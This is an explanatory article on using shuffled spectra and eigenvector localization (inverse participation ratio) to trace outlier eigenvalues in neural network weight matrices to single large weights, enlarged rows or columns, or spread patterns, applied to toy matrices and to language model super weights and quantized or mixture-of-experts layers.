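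Shuffling does change a pattern that spans several cells, because it separates them. Suppose one column contains three learned weights of 35 standard deviations each. Their combined strength is about 61, and they produce one eigenvalue near 5.0. A shuffle usually puts them in different rows and columns, where they produce three eigenvalues near 2.7. The fall in the top eigenvalue shows that the weights were grouped, but the three outliers that remain do not mean that training placed the weights at random.

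The digit-like patterns in the collapsed classifier could contain both very large weights and smaller ones. If a unit's incoming weights form the shape of a digit across 100 pixels, a few of those weights may exceed 20 standard deviations while the rest do not. After a shuffle, the large weights would produce traps and the others would disappear into the bulk. The traps would then come from the learned pattern, but they couldn't be used to recover its shape.

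A global shuffle discards each weight's position, so no statistic of the shuffled matrix can distinguish a learned large weight from an accidental one, but a test of the network's function can. One could swap the largest weights with randomly chosen ones in the same layer, leave the rest in place, and measure accuracy on the training images. The swap does not change the distribution of shuffled spectra. If accuracy falls much more than it does after setting the same large weights to zero, the large weights are harmful in their new positions. If zeroing them alone makes the network misclassify particular training images that it had classified correctly, those weights were part of what it had learned.

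## Using eigenvector localization to find the source of an outlier

Shuffling a weight matrix can show that large weights are enough to produce outliers, but not which weight causes a particular outlier in the original layer. That information is in the outlier's two singular vectors in the original matrix, u with one coordinate per row and v with one coordinate per column. If one huge weight causes the outlier, most of u's squared length is in the coordinate for that weight's row, and most of v's is in the coordinate for its column.

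### Measuring localization

Thamm and colleagues measure localization with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which is the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates of a vector of length one:

IPR(v) = Σᵢ vᵢ⁴.

The IPR is 1/m if all m coordinates have the same size and 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero, so its inverse is roughly the number of coordinates that matter. For example, a vector spread evenly over ten coordinates has an IPR of 0.1, no matter how many zeros it also contains.

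The singular vectors of a Gaussian noise matrix point in random directions, so the m coordinates of each vector behave almost like independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m. This baseline is called the Porter–Thomas distribution. The average fourth power of a standard Gaussian is 3, so a random vector has an IPR of about 3/m. With 250 coordinates, the IPR is about 0.012 and varies by about 0.001 between random vectors.

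Martin and Mahoney use two other measures, which both shrink as a vector becomes more localized. Their localization ratio divides the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates by the largest absolute value. Their participation ratio divides the 2-norm by the 4-norm, so it equals the IPR raised to the power −1/4. The table gives general values, with values for 250 coordinates in brackets.

| Measure | All coordinates equal | Porter–Thomas | One coordinate |
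|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 1/m (0.004) | 3/m (0.012) | 1 |
| Localization ratio | m (250) | (about 66) | 1 |
| Participation ratio | m^(1/4) (4.0) | (m/3)^(1/4) (3.0) | 1 |

The participation ratio contains the same information as the IPR, but the fourth root compresses the values into a narrow range. The localization ratio depends heavily on the largest coordinate.

Another approach, used by Thamm and colleagues, is to run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each vector to check whether its coordinates follow the Porter–Thomas distribution. The ordinary p-value is reasonable here, unlike for eigenvalues, because the coordinates of a random vector are nearly independent. But unlike the IPR, this test does not measure localization directly. Suppose one of 250 coordinates holds 20% of the squared length and the rest are random. The IPR is then about four times the baseline, but the distribution of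 coordinates shifts by only about 0.03, which is less than the typical distance for pure noise. The test can also reject a vector that is not localized, as the toy matrices below show.

### Reading the two vectors of an outlier

The procedure for one layer is:

1. Centre the matrix and compute the singular vectors of every eigenvalue beyond the bulk edge.
2. Compare the IPR of u with 3/N and the IPR of v with 3/M.
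3. If both are far above the baseline, find the weight where the largest coordinate of u meets the largest coordinate of v.
4. Check whether that weight exceeds the single-entry threshold of (NM)^(1/4) standard deviations, and whether its size predicts the observed eigenvalue.

If both vectors are localized and point to one weight of the right size, that weight is the likely cause. If only one is localized, the cause is probably a row or column with unusually large weights. If neither is localized, the outlier comes from a pattern spread over many rows and columns.

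The four toy matrices from earlier sections, taken here without centring so that C keeps its spike, give these approximate values:

| Matrix | IPR of u (baseline 0.003) | IPR of v (baseline 0.012) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, spread pattern | 0.002 | 0.005 | Spread pattern |
| B, one huge entry | 0.59 | 0.84 | Single entry |
| C, constant shift | 0.002 | 0.005 | Spread pattern |
| D, one enlarged row | 0.60 | 0.012 | Enlarged row |

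The IPR values for A and C are below the baseline because their patterns give every coordinate nearly the same size, while the coordinates of a random vector vary more. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would firmly reject the Porter–Thomas distribution for both matrices, even though neither has a localized vector. The IPR does not distinguish A from C, but the signs of the coordinates do, because nearly all the coordinates of C's vectors have the same sign.

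In D, the vector u is concentrated on the enlarged row, while v resembles the row itself. The row's entries are Gaussian noise multiplied by 4, so v matches the Porter–Thomas distribution exactly.

For B, a short calculation gives the two values almost correctly. If v points at the column with the entry of 60, then u is proportional to that column, which also holds 999 noise entries. The large entry's share of the squared length is 3600/(3600 + 999), or 0.78. In the same way, v is nearly proportional to the large entry's row, which holds only 249 noise entries, so the share is 3600/(3600 + 249), or 0.94. The limits that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove for singular vectors are slightly lower, because neither vector points exactly at one coordinate. For an entry of s standard deviations in row r and column c, they become

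u_r² = (s⁴ − NM) / (s²(s² + N)) and v_c² = (s⁴ − NM) / (s²(s² + M)).

For s = 60 these give 0.77 on the 1000-coordinate side and 0.92 on the 250-coordinate side. Squaring them gives the IPRs in the table, since the remaining coordinates add almost nothing.

Localization weakens quickly as the entry approaches the threshold of 22.4:

| Size of entry | Eigenvalue | Share of u on its row | Share of v on its column |
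|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.28 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 3.01 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 4.92 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With an entry of 25, the matching coordinate of u holds only 14% of the squared length, but it still stands out because the largest of 1000 random coordinates usually holds about 1%. For outliers near the bulk edge, checking whether the largest coordinate stands out therefore works better than requiring it to hold most of the squared length. The singular vector for the matrix's shorter side gives the clearer signal. When the entry is below the threshold, its coordinates' shares fall to zero in large matrices, so the top singular vectors don't help find it.

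The singular value τ can also be divided exactly among the weights, because

τ = Σᵢⱼ uᵢ Wᵢⱼ vⱼ.

In matrix B, the entry of 60 contributes about 72% of τ, and the noise contributes the rest. In D, the largest entry contributes about 3%, although u is just as localized as in B. The largest entry's share is useful when both vectors are partly localized and it is unclear whether one weight alone explains the outlier.

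### Localization in heavy-tailed matrices

The formulas for a single entry also apply when the entries have a power-law tail. If the tail index μ is below 4, the largest entry in a large matrix far exceeds the threshold. Both shares then approach 1, and the top singular vectors concentrate on one row and one column. If μ is above 4, the largest entry usually has no noticeable effect on the top singular vectors.

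Eigenvector localization gives a second test of the Pareto model that Martin and Mahoney compared with AlexNet's last layer, because the model and spread-out correlations predict similar eigenvalues but very different singular vectors. Under the Pareto model, the largest weight is typically about 197 standard deviations from zero. Its coordinate should account for about 90% of the squared length of the top singular vector on the 4096-coordinate side and 97% on the 1000-coordinate side. If spread-out correlations produce the tail instead, no single weight should dominate the top singular vectors.

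When the tails are very heavy, even eigenvalues inside the bulk can have localized eigenvectors. In *Localization and delocalization of eigenvectors for heavy-tailed random matrices*, Bordenave and Guionnet (2012) proved that the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices are spread out if the entries have, roughly, a finite average absolute value, which means μ above 1. They found localization when the tails are heavy enough. Their later paper, *Delocalization at small energy for heavy-tailed random matrices* (2016), proves that the same matrix can have both kinds, with eigenvectors spread out at small enough eigenvalues and localized at large enough ones. In light-tailed symmetric matrices, by contrast, all the eigenvectors are spread out.

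Trained layers are unlikely to have tails this heavy, so the single-entry formulas are more useful in practice. Still, the result for very heavy tails suggests that if large independent entries shape most of a layer's spectrum, localization should extend well below the top few eigenvalues.

### Localized vectors in trained networks

Martin and Mahoney measured localization in the first fully connected layer of their scaled-down AlexNet, a 4096 by 384 matrix. Over ten training runs without explicit regularization, the vectors of the spikes tended to be more localized than those of the bulk by every measure they used, including an entropy computed from a histogram of the coordinates. The effect was weaker in the second layer, whose spikes were closer to the bulk. It tended to be stronger when they added dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or a penalty on large weights, both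 of which can push the spikes further out.

These measurements use only v, the eigenvectors of X. They show that the spikes are concentrated in some of the 384 columns, but without u they do not show whether the cause is a single large entry or an enlarged column. The same layer's shuffled spectrum had a crisp MP edge, so no weight can be far above the threshold of about 35 standard deviations. The localization in this layer therefore comes from how training arranged the weights, perhaps because a few units have larger weights than the others.

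A strong outlier with spread-out eigenvectors can be just as structured as one with localized eigenvectors. Martin and Mahoney interpret localization as a sign of structure, and write that when a perturbation of a random matrix is large, its information concentrates on a few components of the outlying eigenvectors. This holds for some perturbations, but not for matrix A. Its pattern is as strong as B's, and strengthening it further would make the vectors more even.

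Thamm and colleagues tested many more vectors against the Porter–Thomas baseline. Their main example is a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained to classify small colour images. In its second hidden layer, most singular vectors were consistent with random ones, and the p-values fell only for the largest singular values. They found the same pattern in large pretrained image models, and the IPR results matched it for the largest singular values. In one convolutional layer, the vectors with the smallest singular values also deviated, but they consider that result less reliable because the matrix had a rank of only 300. *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices* also reports significant deviations only at the largest singular values.

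These tests locate the learned part of the weights in the top of the spectrum, but they are less suited to finding the source of a particular outlier. Thamm and colleagues average the p-values over 15 neighbouring singular values to show the trend. If one vector in the group is completely localized and the other 14 are random, the average falls only from about 0.50 to 0.47. They also analyse only the vectors on the shorter side of each matrix. Finding a large weight requires a separate p-value for each outlier on both sides of the matrix.

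The first layer of Prakash and Martin's digit classifier is easier to interpret because each of its 784 rows corresponds to a pixel. Prakash and Martin display the layer's top singular vector as an image at three stages of training. The image looks like noise before the network generalizes, shows a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and resembles an 8 after the collapse.

They extend the method to the later layers by tracing those layers' top vectors back to the pixels. The second layer's top vector assigns a number to each unit of the first hidden layer. Multiplying each unit's incoming weights by its number and adding up the results gives another image. After the collapse, these images also show digit strokes. But the calculation leaves out the ReLU between the layers, so the image is only a rough guide to which inputs activate the pattern.

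If the top eigenvector looks like a digit, that is evidence that the top eigenvalue does not come from a single weight. If the digit covers about 100 pixels evenly, its IPR is about 0.01, compared with 0.004 for a random vector of this length and nearly 1 for a single pixel. Prakash and Martin call the late pattern localized, and it is confined to one part of the image, but its IPR shows that it is still spread over many pixels.

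The layer also contains the weight of −14.8, about 90 standard deviations from zero by the earlier rough estimate. On its own, that weight would put about 90% of the vector's squared length on one pixel, and the image would be a single bright dot. Since the image shows a digit, the digit pattern is probably stronger than this weight or includes it. If the pattern doesn't include the weight, the weight should appear in a lower-ranked pair of singular vectors.

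Prakash and Martin used the leading vector to select the units whose incoming weights look like digits, so those images show the layer's strongest patterns rather than its typical units. In the latest version of the paper, they call the images of the leading vectors descriptive and test whether a direction matters by editing the network.

### Where the diagnosis can go wrong

Localization shows where an outlier comes from, but not whether training put something useful there. A ReLU network applies its nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately, so a learned feature can belong to a single unit. Suppose training gives one first-layer unit large incoming weights in the shape of a digit. The outlier's vector on the unit side is then localized on that unit, and its vector on the pixel side shows the digit. The outlier does come from an enlarged column, but that column is also a learned pattern.

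In this example the other vector reveals the pattern, but a learned pattern can also look random. Thamm and colleagues describe a network that learns to imitate another network with random weights. Even if it imitates that network perfectly, comparing its weights with random matrix theory cannot locate what it learned, because the correct weights are themselves random. The vector v of matrix D would look the same whether D's enlarged row held noise or weights copied from the random network.

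When two outliers have nearly equal singular values, their singular vectors can mix. If several added patterns have the same strength, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem gives only the share of each singular vector that lies in the space the patterns span together, not how that share is divided among the patterns.

If matrix B had a second entry of 60 in a different row and column, each of the two vectors v could split its squared length between the two columns. An even split would halve the IPR from 0.84 to 0.42. With ten such entries, the IPR could fall to about 0.08, and the outliers would seem to come from a pattern over ten rows and ten columns. This mixing is strong when the entries differ by about one standard deviation, the size of the noise that links them, but entries of 60 and 80 hardly mix.

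One solution is to treat outliers with similar singular values as a group. The sum of their terms τuvᵀ is a matrix that stays the same however the vectors mix within the group. In the example with two entries of 60, this matrix is about 59 in the two correct cells and much smaller elsewhere. Grouping is likely to matter for layers with dozens of outliers, many of them close together near the cutoff.

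Localization and the shuffling test both depend on the coordinates in which the matrix is written. Multiplying matrix B on each side by a random orthogonal matrix leaves every singular value unchanged but spreads the large entry over the whole matrix. The singular vectors then look random, and a global shuffle removes the outlier.

Rotating the coordinates of hidden units followed by a ReLU would change what the network computes, so those coordinates have a definite meaning. Between two linear layers, the second layer can undo a rotation of the first, so a localized vector there reflects only how the network happens to store its weights. Input coordinates can also be a matter of choice. If we described each image by its similarity to a set of templates instead of by its pixels, and one template was the 8, the digit-shaped vector would have a single large coordinate.

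### Deleting the entry to confirm the cause

If the two vectors point to one weight, a direct check is to set that weight to zero in the original matrix and recompute the spectrum. The bulk edge, calculated from the variance of the ordinary weights, should be the same before and after the edit. If the outlier disappears, it depended on that weight. The table shows the result for four 1000 by 250 matrices.

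| Matrix | Weight set to zero | Top eigenvalue before | Top eigenvalue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, one huge entry | The entry of 60 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Three entries of 35 in one column | One of the three | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| D, one enlarged row | The largest in that row | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| A, spread pattern | The largest in the matrix | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The check is needed for cases like the second matrix, where three weights together produce the outlier. Both vectors are localized, with an IPR of about 0.84 for v and 0.20 for u, which could be mistaken for the effect of a single entry. Deleting all three weights removes the outlier. Deleting only one lowers it but does not remove it, because the other two still form a pattern of strength 49.

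When an outlier is localized on only one side, the corresponding check is to rescale the whole row or column to a typical norm. This removes the spike in matrix D, but it would also remove a learned pattern confined to that row. The check therefore confirms the outlier's location without showing whether the row's contents are noise.

When a layer has several outliers, it is best to delete the located weights one at a time, restoring each before testing the next. If each outlier comes from a different weight, each deletion should remove one outlier and leave the others almost unchanged. This links each outlier to a cause more directly than zeroing the K largest weights together, which Prakash and Martin did in their collapsed classifier.

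We can use the same method on a shuffled matrix to investigate the 22.8 outliers that remained in that experiment. Prakash and Martin remark that the surviving outliers "frequently localize", which is what large weights would produce. A trap caused by one weight should point to a single cell, and the saved permutation shows where that weight was in the original layer. A trap caused by several moderate weights that landed in the same row should point to that row and to each weight's column. In the 1000 by 250 matrix, two weights of 20 standard deviations in one row would put about 27% of u on that row and 23% of v on each of their two columns. Deleting either weight would remove the outlier, because the other is below the threshold on its own.

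## Applying the tests to language model weights

Most of the shuffled spectra described so far come from small networks. A language model has hundreds of weight matrices, many with tens of millions of entries. Researchers have found that some of those entries are extremely large and essential to the model, but such an entry does not always produce an outlier eigenvalue.

In Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, for example, a vector of 4096 numbers called the residual stream runs through the whole model. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, first with an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and then with a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward block expands the vector to 11,008 hidden units, then compresses the result back to 4096 numbers with a matrix called the down projection.

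### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing one "super weight" in an early down projection of Llama-7B destroys the model's ability to write text. The table compares removing this weight with removing the 7,000 largest other weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perfect model would score 1.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
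|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Set the super weight to zero | 35.1% | 1211 |
| Set 7,000 other large weights to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Set the super weight to zero but restore the activation it produces | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight. The super weight is special because its input is a hidden unit whose activation is already large. The weight multiplies this activation and writes the product to one dimension of the residual stream, where it stays at nearly the same value through the later layers, regardless of the prompt. Restoring the product by hand recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

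Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, using the weights' published positions. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000, and removing six from Phi-3-mini raised it from 9.5 to about 3,500. Removing a single weight from Mistral-7B made perplexity infinite.

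In five other models, the researchers instead removed the two largest down-projection weights, and performance hardly changed. One of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B (1.20 compared with 0.83), so size alone doesn't make a weight important. The five models may still have super weights, because the researchers chose the weights by size and did not look for unusual activations.

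### Whether a super weight appears in the spectrum

With N = 11,008 and M = 4096, a single entry produces an outlier only if it exceeds (11,008 × 4096)^(1/4), or about 82, standard deviations. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) gives the same threshold for a rank-one pattern as σ(M/N)^(1/4), for a matrix already divided by √N. For an entry of 90 standard deviations, the predicted eigenvalue is 0.02 above the bulk edge of 2.59, a gap about five times the typical fluctuation.

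The published sizes allow a rough comparison for OLMo-1B, whose down projections are 2048 by 8192 and have a threshold of 64 standard deviations. Subramanian and colleagues report that the model's super weights average 0.206 in magnitude, about 58 times their neighbours. If the neighbours are Gaussian and typical of the layer, the standard deviation is about 0.0044 and an average super weight is about 47 standard deviations from zero, which is below the threshold. A weight of 0.83 in a layer with the same spread would be about 190 standard deviations from zero and would produce an obvious outlier. It is therefore possible that only some super weights appear in the spectrum.

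An entry below the threshold can still dominate a layer's output. Suppose the hidden activations are typically about 1 in size. The 11,008 ordinary weights leading to one output dimension then contribute a total of about √11,008, or 105, in units of the weights' standard deviation. A weight of 50 standard deviations contributes 50 if its own activation is 1, but 10,000 if its activation is 200, which is about 95 times as much as all the others together. The spectrum is the same in both cases because it depends only on the weights.

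Rescaling can hide a visible super weight without changing the model. A super weight of 100 standard deviations produces an eigenvalue of about 2.69. If we divide all of its hidden unit's weights in the down projection by 1.5 and multiply the same unit's weights in the up projection (one of the two matrices that expand the residual stream) by 1.5, the changes cancel exactly, because the unit's activation in Llama's feed-forward block is proportional to its up-projection weights. The super weight is now about 67 standard deviations, below the threshold. The enlarged row in the up projection doesn't produce a spike either, because a row in a matrix of this shape must be enlarged by more than about 1.6 to do so. Neither matrix has an outlier, but removing the super weight would do exactly as much damage as before.

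### Outlier dimensions

Large activations also occur along whole dimensions of the residual stream. Yu and colleagues describe two earlier findings. In 2021, Olga Kovaleva and colleagues reported that outlier weights emerge early in pretraining and cause spikes at particular output dimensions, and that disabling these weights significantly harms the model. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that language models above a certain size have a small set of dimensions with exceptionally large activations, which are crucial to the quality of a compressed model.

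If the weights for such a dimension are also larger than the rest, the matrix has a column of larger entries. This holds for both the up and down projections, because after any transposition needed to make N at least M, the rows of both correspond to hidden units and the columns to residual stream dimensions.

Enlarged columns are much easier to detect than large entries. In an 11,008 by 4096 matrix, a column produces a spike if its weights are more than about 27% larger than those in the other columns. The table gives the approximate top eigenvalue for four kinds of structure added to Gaussian noise with a bulk edge of 2.6.

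| Structure | Original | Global shuffle | Row-wise shuffle | Column-wise shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of 50 standard deviations | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| One entry of 100 standard deviations | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| One column multiplied by 3 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| One row multiplied by 3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

As with the toy matrices, the global shuffle distinguishes a large entry above the threshold from an enlarged row or column. The other two shuffles show whether a row or a column is enlarged.

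Super weights that share a row or column complicate this interpretation. Yu and colleagues list two super weights in one layer of OLMo-1B that write to the same dimension of the residual stream, and three in one layer of Phi-3-mini that read from the same hidden unit. Two entries of 50 standard deviations in one column form a pattern of strength 71, above OLMo-1B's threshold of 64. A global shuffle usually separates them and removes the outlier, while a column-wise shuffle keeps them in the same column, so the shuffles give the same result as they would for an enlarged column. The singular vector on the row side distinguishes the two cases. It is concentrated on two hidden units if two weights cause the outlier, and spread over thousands if the whole column is enlarged.

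A dimension can have large activations without an enlarged column, so measuring activations can't replace checking the weights. A single super weight can produce a large activation, which the residual stream then carries through the later layers.

### Matrices that need special treatment

An embedding table has one row for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training updates common tokens far more often than rare ones, so the rows can differ in scale. The tables also have far more rows than columns. In a table of 128,000 tokens by 4096 dimensions, a single entry must exceed 151 standard deviations to produce an outlier, but a column whose entries are only about 9% larger than the others' can produce one. A long tail that disappears after a global shuffle is therefore weak evidence of correlations, and the row-wise and column-wise controls are essential.

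Prakash and Martin treated embedding tables differently in their two transformers. They included the modular-addition network's token embedding, which had seven traps, tied for the most of any matrix. In the GPT-2-style model, they left out the table that encodes each token's position because it is not "a standard learned linear map". Reporting embedding tables separately from the other matrices would make trap counts easier to compare.

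Some models store the attention query, key and value matrices as one fused matrix. Suppose each of the three is 4096 by 4096 and contains independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for queries and keys and 0.5 for values. The top eigenvalue of the fused matrix is about 2.04. A global shuffle mixes entries with different scales and lowers it to 1.87, which could be mistaken for a loss of correlations. Fusing the matrices also raises the single-entry threshold from 64 to 84 standard deviations, so a large entry can go undetected. Splitting the matrix before the test avoids both problems.

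The same applies to mixture-of-experts models, which divide the feed-forward block into many smaller expert networks and use only a few for each token. If a layer has 32 experts with 3000 by 3000 matrices, the threshold is 55 standard deviations for each expert but 130 for all of them stacked together. Analyzing experts separately matters because a few can be essential. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of 6,144 experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B produce repetitive, uninformative text. The paper links these experts to extreme activations in the down projection's output.

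**Normalization gains.** Before each block, the model normalizes the residual stream and usually multiplies each dimension by a learned number called a gain. Multiplying the gains into the next matrix doesn't change what the model computes. But if one gain is three times the others, it enlarges an ordinary column, and the top eigenvalue can rise from 2.6 to 9.4. The LessWrong post *Basic facts about language model internals* notes that gains often have outlier dimensions too, and suggests a connection with the outlier dimensions in the activations.

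Yu and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B's gains suppress its super activation, in which case including the gains would shrink the column rather than enlarge it. OLMo's normalization has no learned gains, which makes it convenient for the shuffling test. OLMo also has super weights, so learned gains are not necessary to produce them.

**Quantized weights.** Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often as one of 16 codes plus a scale shared by a block of weights. Shuffling the codes would be a mistake because it ignores the scales, which hold most of the information about large entries. If the codes run from 0 to 15, they also have a large mean, which produces an outlier unless the researcher subtracts it.

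Converting the codes back to weights does not fully restore the original weights. Under the rounding rule that Yu and colleagues describe, one entry of 100 standard deviations makes each 4-bit step about 15 standard deviations wide, so the ordinary weights in its block all round to the same value. To avoid this, they clip the large weights before rounding and restore only the super weight afterwards. Shuffling a model compressed this way may therefore produce fewer outliers than shuffling the original.

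Other quantization methods can create outliers. AWQ, which enlarges important channels before rounding, multiplies the super weight in Llama-7B by 12. A weight of 50 standard deviations would become one of 600 unless the analyst reversed the scaling before the test. Using the unquantized weights is safer where developers have released them.

### Spectral comparisons of language models

Outlier dimensions could explain part of Liu's finding that nearly all of 192 language-model matrices had heavier tails than their shuffled copies. Repeating the comparison with column-wise shuffles and sign randomization would show how much of the tail remains unexplained.

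Nishikawa and colleagues note that others, including Staats and colleagues and Dantas and colleagues, have studied how well the MP law fits transformer spectra. Such a fit cannot distinguish the effects of large entries from those of correlations, and the number of outliers depends on the fitting method. In an image classifier layer with 1024 singular values, Nishikawa and colleagues counted 226 beyond the edge with one method and 260 with another.

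Prakash and Martin applied their trap test to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2025. They plot the number of traps in each layer but do not state the counts. They describe the number as large and suggest that such models "may be inadvertently overfitting their training data", but their limitations section calls the results "screening evidence only" and says the results do not establish harmful behaviour. Their February paper had already mentioned traps in these models, without showing them, and an unusually large number of layers with α below 2.

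The case for overfitting is much weaker here than in the small networks, because Prakash and Martin analysed only the released weights. They had no earlier checkpoints and no measured loss of accuracy to go with the traps.

Super weights may also explain some traps, since a weight that a model needs can produce a trap if it is large enough. Yu and colleagues found that slightly enlarging super weights improved average accuracy by a small amount in several models, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the traps were harmful.

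Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, and OpenAI released their expert weights in a 4-bit format. Prakash and Martin do not explain how they converted these weights or whether they analysed each expert separately, and either choice could change the counts.

The researchers could first compare the largest weight in each matrix with that matrix's threshold, to find which traps a single entry could explain. They could then suppress individual traps and measure accuracy on real tasks, as they did in the smaller models. Counting traps throughout the pretraining of an open model such as OLMo would show whether traps also appear while a language model is still improving.
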